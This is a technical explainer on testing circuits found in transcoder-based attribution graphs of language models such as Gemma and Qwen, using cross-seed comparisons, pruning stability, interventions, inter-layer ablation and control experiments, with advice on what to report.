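Graphs built from transcoders trained with different seeds can all show a path that the language model doesn't use, so comparing graphs isn't enough to test a circuit. A researcher also has to change something inside the original model and check the result against the graph. It makes sense to write down the claim first, then compare graphs from transcoders that differ in one training choice at a time, and intervene on the model last.

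### Writing down the claim

Lindsey and colleagues describe an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas activate features that promote "Austin", but the graph also has paths that go directly from Dallas to Austin. This graph could support claims at three levels, and different evidence would count against each.

| Level | Claim | Evidence against it |
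|---|---|---|
| Feature | The model has a separate unit for Texas, which this feature captures | Other dictionaries divide the same information differently |
| Supernode | Information about Texas contributes to "Austin" | Removing that information leaves "Austin" just as likely |
| Route | The model gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin | Later layers find "Austin" without using what earlier layers wrote about Texas |

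Most explanations of model behavior are claims about supernodes or routes. Someone who only wants to use the Texas feature as a detector doesn't need it to reappear in other dictionaries, and can test it on new prompts instead.

The claim should also state which prompts it covers. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not its general method for addition. Likewise, a graph for one prompt about Dallas can't establish how the model finds state capitals in general.

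### Tracing with public dictionaries

Researchers can compare transcoders from several public collections without training their own. McDougall and colleagues list the options for Gemma 3, and Hanna and colleagues list the transcoders that work with circuit-tracer. Jakob Hansen links to public cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 that also work with circuit-tracer.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
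|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | 16k or 256k features per layer, L0 of 10 or 100, with or without skip connections | 256k or 512k features, L0 of 50 or 150, with or without skip connections |
| Gemma 3, 4B, 12B and 27B | Same options | None |
| Gemma 2 2B | One set, from Gemma Scope | 426k or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | One set | 524k features |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | One set for each of five sizes | Available for some models |
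| GPT-OSS 20B | None | One set |

The Gemma 3 collection has eight sets of per-layer transcoders for each model. A researcher can start with one set and change its width, L0 or skip connections one at a time, which takes four graphs in total. Tracing the prompt with all eight sets would also show whether one choice changes the effect of another, for example whether width matters more when L0 is low.

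Gemma 3 270M also allows a fairly close comparison of architectures. Across the model's 18 layers, the smallest and sparsest per-layer set has 288k features, with about 180 active per token. If the cross-layer figures are totals for all layers, the closest cross-layer set has 256k features, with about 150 active per token. The same team trained both sets, whereas different teams trained the Gemma 2 transcoders behind the disagreement over the MIT license.

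There are fewer options for comparing seeds. McDougall and colleagues provide extra seeds for the cross-layer transcoders of the two smallest models, at one combination of width and L0. Their extra seeds for per-layer transcoders cover only four layers of each model, which isn't enough for a full graph. They initialize the cross-layer transcoders from single-layer dictionaries, and if different seeds start from the same dictionaries, agreement between them is weaker evidence.

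Researchers who can't find the variant they need can train their own cross-layer transcoders with a library from Draye and colleagues. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* also recommends clt-training, an EleutherAI library for researchers with few GPUs.

The version of the tracing software matters too. Decode Research, which maintains circuit-tracer, fixed a bug in version 0.3.1 that made error nodes too large for skip transcoders because the software left the skip connection out of the error calculation. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder reconstructs 3 with its features and 1.5 with its skip connection, the error should be 0.5, but the bug made it 2. Anyone who compared transcoders with and without skip connections in an affected version could have mistaken this bug for an effect of the architecture.

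### Comparing graphs at the level of the claim

To compare supernodes, researchers need to group features by the same rule in every graph before pruning. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to automate the grouping. The method works with neurons and with both kinds of transcoder, so it is useful for comparing them. However, it ignores each feature's layer and token position and the connections between features, and the paper tests it on only one model and one set of transcoders. A person should therefore still check the groups, preferably without knowing which dictionary each graph came from.

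The comparison also needs edges between groups. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ as a weighted average:

$$\hat{A}_{T,S} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} \hat{A}_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

Here $\hat{A}_{t,s}$ is the rescaled edge from node $s$ to node $t$, and $x_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. Nodes that mainly copy other members of their supernode get less weight.

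Suppose a per-layer graph has two Texas nodes. The first gets 60% of its input from Dallas and none from the second. The second gets 20% from Dallas and 75% from the first. If each node is weighted by the share of its input that comes from outside the group, the edge from Dallas to the group is (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) / 1.25 = 0.52. A plain average would give 0.4. If a cross-layer graph has a single Texas node that gets 60% of its input from Dallas, the weighted average correctly makes the two graphs look more similar than the plain average does.

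#### Counting over pruning settings

Some differences between graphs come from pruning, so it helps to know how sensitive each graph is to the thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same attribution graph with $B$ different pairs of node and edge thresholds. The stability of an edge $e$ is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right]$$

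$E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that survive setting $b$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the edge is in that set and 0 otherwise. Edges that survive every setting are "core", those that survive at least half but not all are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". The core edges form the consensus circuit.

If each setting is stricter than the last on both thresholds, the consensus is the strictest graph. Parekh avoids this by pairing a stricter node threshold with a looser edge threshold. One setting keeps nodes with 60% of the influence and edges with 99%, while another keeps nodes with 90% and edges with 95%.

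Parekh reports that consensus circuits for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were about 40 times smaller than the union of the pruned graphs. This ratio depends heavily on how far apart the pruning settings are. The 40-fold figure matches an analysis with only three settings, in which 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, survived at every setting. If those settings were nested, as in another experiment with 625 core edges, the consensus was just the strictest graph.

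To test whether the consensus nodes affect the output, Parekh replaced their activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift on 20 prompts was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in the union. This is good evidence that the consensus contains important nodes.

The evidence for individual edges is weaker. Stability had a Spearman correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablation (switching components off), where 1 would mean identical rankings. With five crossed settings on Gemma, the consensus retained more influence than a random set of edges of the same size on only 20 of 50 prompts, rising to 37 with nine settings. An edge can therefore survive every threshold yet have little effect on the model.

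#### Counting over seeds and widths

CIRCUS varies the pruning but not the dictionary, so a feature that appears with only one seed can still have core edges. The same count can test the dictionary if each $E^{(b)}$ comes from a different transcoder and the edges connect supernodes rather than individual features. The table shows an invented result for five seeds.

| Edge | Seeds with the edge | Stability | Class |
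|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas | 5 | 1.0 | Core |
| Texas to "Austin" | 5 | 1.0 | Core |
| Dallas to "Austin" | 3 | 0.6 | Contingent |
| "Capital" to Texas | 1 | 0.2 | Noise |

Researchers making a claim about a route should count how often the whole route appears, because two edges that each appear with four of five seeds may appear together with only three.

Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. An edge that appears with only 55% of all possible seeds still has a 5% chance of appearing in all five graphs, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. With 20 seeds, an edge would have to appear with about 86% of all possible seeds to have the same 5% chance of appearing in every graph. Reporting "five of five" is therefore more informative than calling an edge "core".

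This calculation doesn't apply to widths, because the widths a researcher chooses aren't a random sample. An edge that appears only with the widest dictionary may belong to a rare concept that the narrower ones couldn't learn, so a researcher shouldn't dismiss it as noise. Before counting any edge as absent, a researcher should look for it in the unpruned graph.

### How well graphs predict interventions

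Ameisen and colleagues tested attribution graphs against interventions on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the original model and measured the change in later features' activations. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Influence was also better than direct edge weights or activations at predicting which features would change the model's output.

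A rank correlation of 0.72 means that the graph ranks effects fairly well. It doesn't show that the graph predicts their size, because it uses only their order. It also doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts increases and decreases, because Ameisen and colleagues used absolute values.

Their comparison of perturbations in the local replacement model and the original covers both size and direction. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If $c$ is the cosine similarity, $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by that of the true change, and the error is relative to the true change, then

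$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

For $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is exactly 0.4, so the averages are consistent with predicted changes that are about the right size but point about 37 degrees away from the true ones.

The predictions became much less accurate over later layers, especially about the size of changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because normalization in the local replacement model can't respond to the perturbation. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of changes and made larger errors in their size. It is therefore safer to test a long route in several short stages, and larger dictionaries still need testing despite their better replacement scores.

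#### Effects that interventions almost guarantee

Some successful interventions are weak evidence because the method almost guarantees them. Suppose a graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which activate features for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features removes their decoder vectors from the residual stream. With attention frozen, the input to the Texas features must fall, because the edge between the two groups measures exactly that linear effect. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the result is certain if the intervention ends at the layer where the Texas features read their input. The effects on the "Austin" features and the final answer are more informative.

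Varying the range of layers in the intervention can also help test a route. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Extending the intervention into those layers holds their MLP outputs fixed, which should block part of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. Reporting only the layer with the largest effect leaves out this test.

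The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. Setting the feature for "A as the second letter" to the negative of its normal activation barely changed the acronym, but setting it to −5 times that activation had a clear effect. Testing only one strength could therefore be misleading, and a very strong intervention may push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

Predicting the exact output of an intervention is a stricter test than predicting only the direction of the change. In the 36 + 59 example, the model answered 98 when the features for the 6 were suppressed, which looked as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, which counts against that explanation.

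### Finding a step that the graph leaves out

Steering a feature can show that it matters, but circuits with different numbers of steps can respond in the same way. Suppose that in the original model A activates B and B activates C, each with a weight of 1. A graph that leaves out B shows a direct edge from A to C, also with a weight of 1. Lowering A by 2 lowers C by 2 in both the model and the graph. To tell the two circuits apart, a researcher has to lower A while holding B fixed. C would still fall by 2 if the graph were right, but in the original model it wouldn't change.

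*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses this approach to study how Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct word is "an" because "accountant" should follow it. In the graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "a" or "an".

Hanna and Ameisen first ablated the "accountant" features and similar ones on other prompts. This made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. On prompts where the models had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by five made them much more likely to choose it. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, although ablating random features sometimes hurt performance.

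These results could still have come from the "accountant" features acting directly on "an". When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much smaller, so a large part of the original effect must have passed through other features. This supports the route in the graph much better than the first experiment alone.

#### Removing information between layers

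Freezing features works only if the dictionary has features for the missing step. Otherwise, the researcher has to intervene on the information that passes between the model's own layers. The researchers who built the XOR network consider this inter-layer ablation the cleanest way to distinguish one feature that several layers compute together from a multi-step circuit.

For the Dallas prompt, the test could work as follows:

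1. Estimate the direction that represents Texas. Comparing average activations on prompts about different states avoids relying on the dictionary under test.
2. Remove this direction only from the input to the later MLPs, as in the test for verb tense in the MIT license.
3. Measure what those MLPs write, as well as the model's final answer.

The result depends on whether the MLPs' output changes and whether they write in the same direction as the earlier layer.

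| Effect on the later MLPs' output | Direction they write in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Same as the earlier layer | The layers compute one feature together |
| Much weaker | Same as the earlier layer | The later layers amplify the feature |
| Much weaker | A new direction | The later layers use the feature to compute another one |

Only in the third case would a single cross-layer feature hide a real intermediate result, as it did for the XOR network.

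Real models are harder to test. Removing a direction can create an input the model would never encounter, so replacing the Texas information with the corresponding information from a prompt about Oakland is a better test. If the later MLPs then promote "Sacramento", they use the state to find the capital. Changing a random direction by the same amount provides a baseline.

The test should measure the later MLPs' output as well as the final answer, which can be misleading on its own. The shortcuts from Dallas to Austin may keep "Austin" likely even if the model also uses the route through Texas.

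### Controls for the dictionary and the prompts

#### Neurons as nodes

A useful control is to build the graph from the model's own MLP neurons. These neurons don't depend on a transcoder's training, so if the same route appears in their graph, it can't be an artifact of that training. There is already some evidence of this in the state-capitals task, where small groups of neurons seem to carry out steps such as finding a city's state.

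The route's absence from the neuron graph is only weak evidence against the route, because superposition may be the reason it is missing. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons above a threshold. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* makes a first comparison of neuron and transcoder graphs for the capitals task, with automated grouping for both.

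#### A model with random weights

A transcoder trained on a language model with random weights shows how much apparent structure can arise without the model having learned anything. The researcher keeps the architecture, the text and the transcoder's training settings the same, and traces the same prompts with "Austin" as the chosen output. Some features may still have clear labels. For example, a random network gives the word "Dallas" its own input vector, so a feature that detects this word isn't evidence of learned geography.

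If graphs from the random model have equally good labels and replacement scores, those measures don't support the circuit. Intervention results and reappearance across seeds are better evidence. Reappearance across seeds did identify the random GPT-2 in the SAE experiments.

#### Variation between prompts

Circuits can vary even when their nodes are whole model components, such as attention heads and MLPs, rather than dictionary features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied circuits of this kind in GPT-2 small. They calculated the exact effect of every edge on a task where the model must identify the right person in a sentence. Across prompts for this task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

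Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated the circuit search. The resulting circuits overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. When they paraphrased the prompts, the index was 0.80. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap much more, to as little as 0.07 with the median circuit.

These values aren't direct benchmarks for transcoders, because attribution graphs have different nodes. But they show that testing a claim about a task requires several prompts as well as several dictionaries. Suppose Texas features account for 30% of the influence on the Dallas prompt, while the corresponding state features account for 18% on the Oakland prompt and 11% on the Miami prompt. If switching dictionaries changes each figure by only two percentage points, most of the variation comes from the prompts, and training transcoders with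 more seeds would do little to make the general claim more certain.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index from resampled prompts and justifying the chosen settings. For transcoder graphs, a researcher can use the same resampled prompts with every dictionary and report variation across prompts separately from variation across dictionaries.

### What to report

A good report states the result at the level of detail that the tests support. For the Dallas prompt, it might state that the route through Texas appeared with all three dictionaries tested, which differed in width and architecture, and that replacing Texas with California changed the answer on 17 of 20 prompts. If the individual Texas features differed between the dictionaries, the report should make no claim about them. It should also mention any untested choices, such as the seed.

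The checks vary widely in how much compute they need. In Parekh's experiments, which used short prompts on small models, pruning one graph in several ways took 0.19 seconds. That was 5.5% of the time needed to build the graph, so building it took about 3.5 seconds. Build time grows with the number of active features, so long prompts and dense dictionaries take longer. According to Hanna and colleagues, a free online GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough to trace prompts in Gemma 2 2B. New training runs need far more compute, so it makes sense to start with public dictionaries and interventions.

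| What to report | Cost |
|---|---|
| The claim, its level and the prompts it covers | None |
| The dictionary's architecture, training text, width, L0 and seed, and the software version | None |
| Replacement score and errors at the important tokens | Little beyond building the graph |
| Edge stability over pruning settings | About 5% more computing time |
| Agreement between public dictionaries | One graph per dictionary, plus grouping |
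| Agreement between new seeds | One training run per seed, such as the 210 GPU hours estimated for Gemma 2 2B |
| Interventions, with their strengths, layers and random baselines | At least one model run per intervention and prompt |
| Inter-layer ablation | A few model runs per prompt, plus the work of finding the direction |
| Neuron graph | No training, but many more nodes to process and interpret |
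| Random-model control | Another full training run |
| Variation between prompts | One graph and one set of interventions per prompt |
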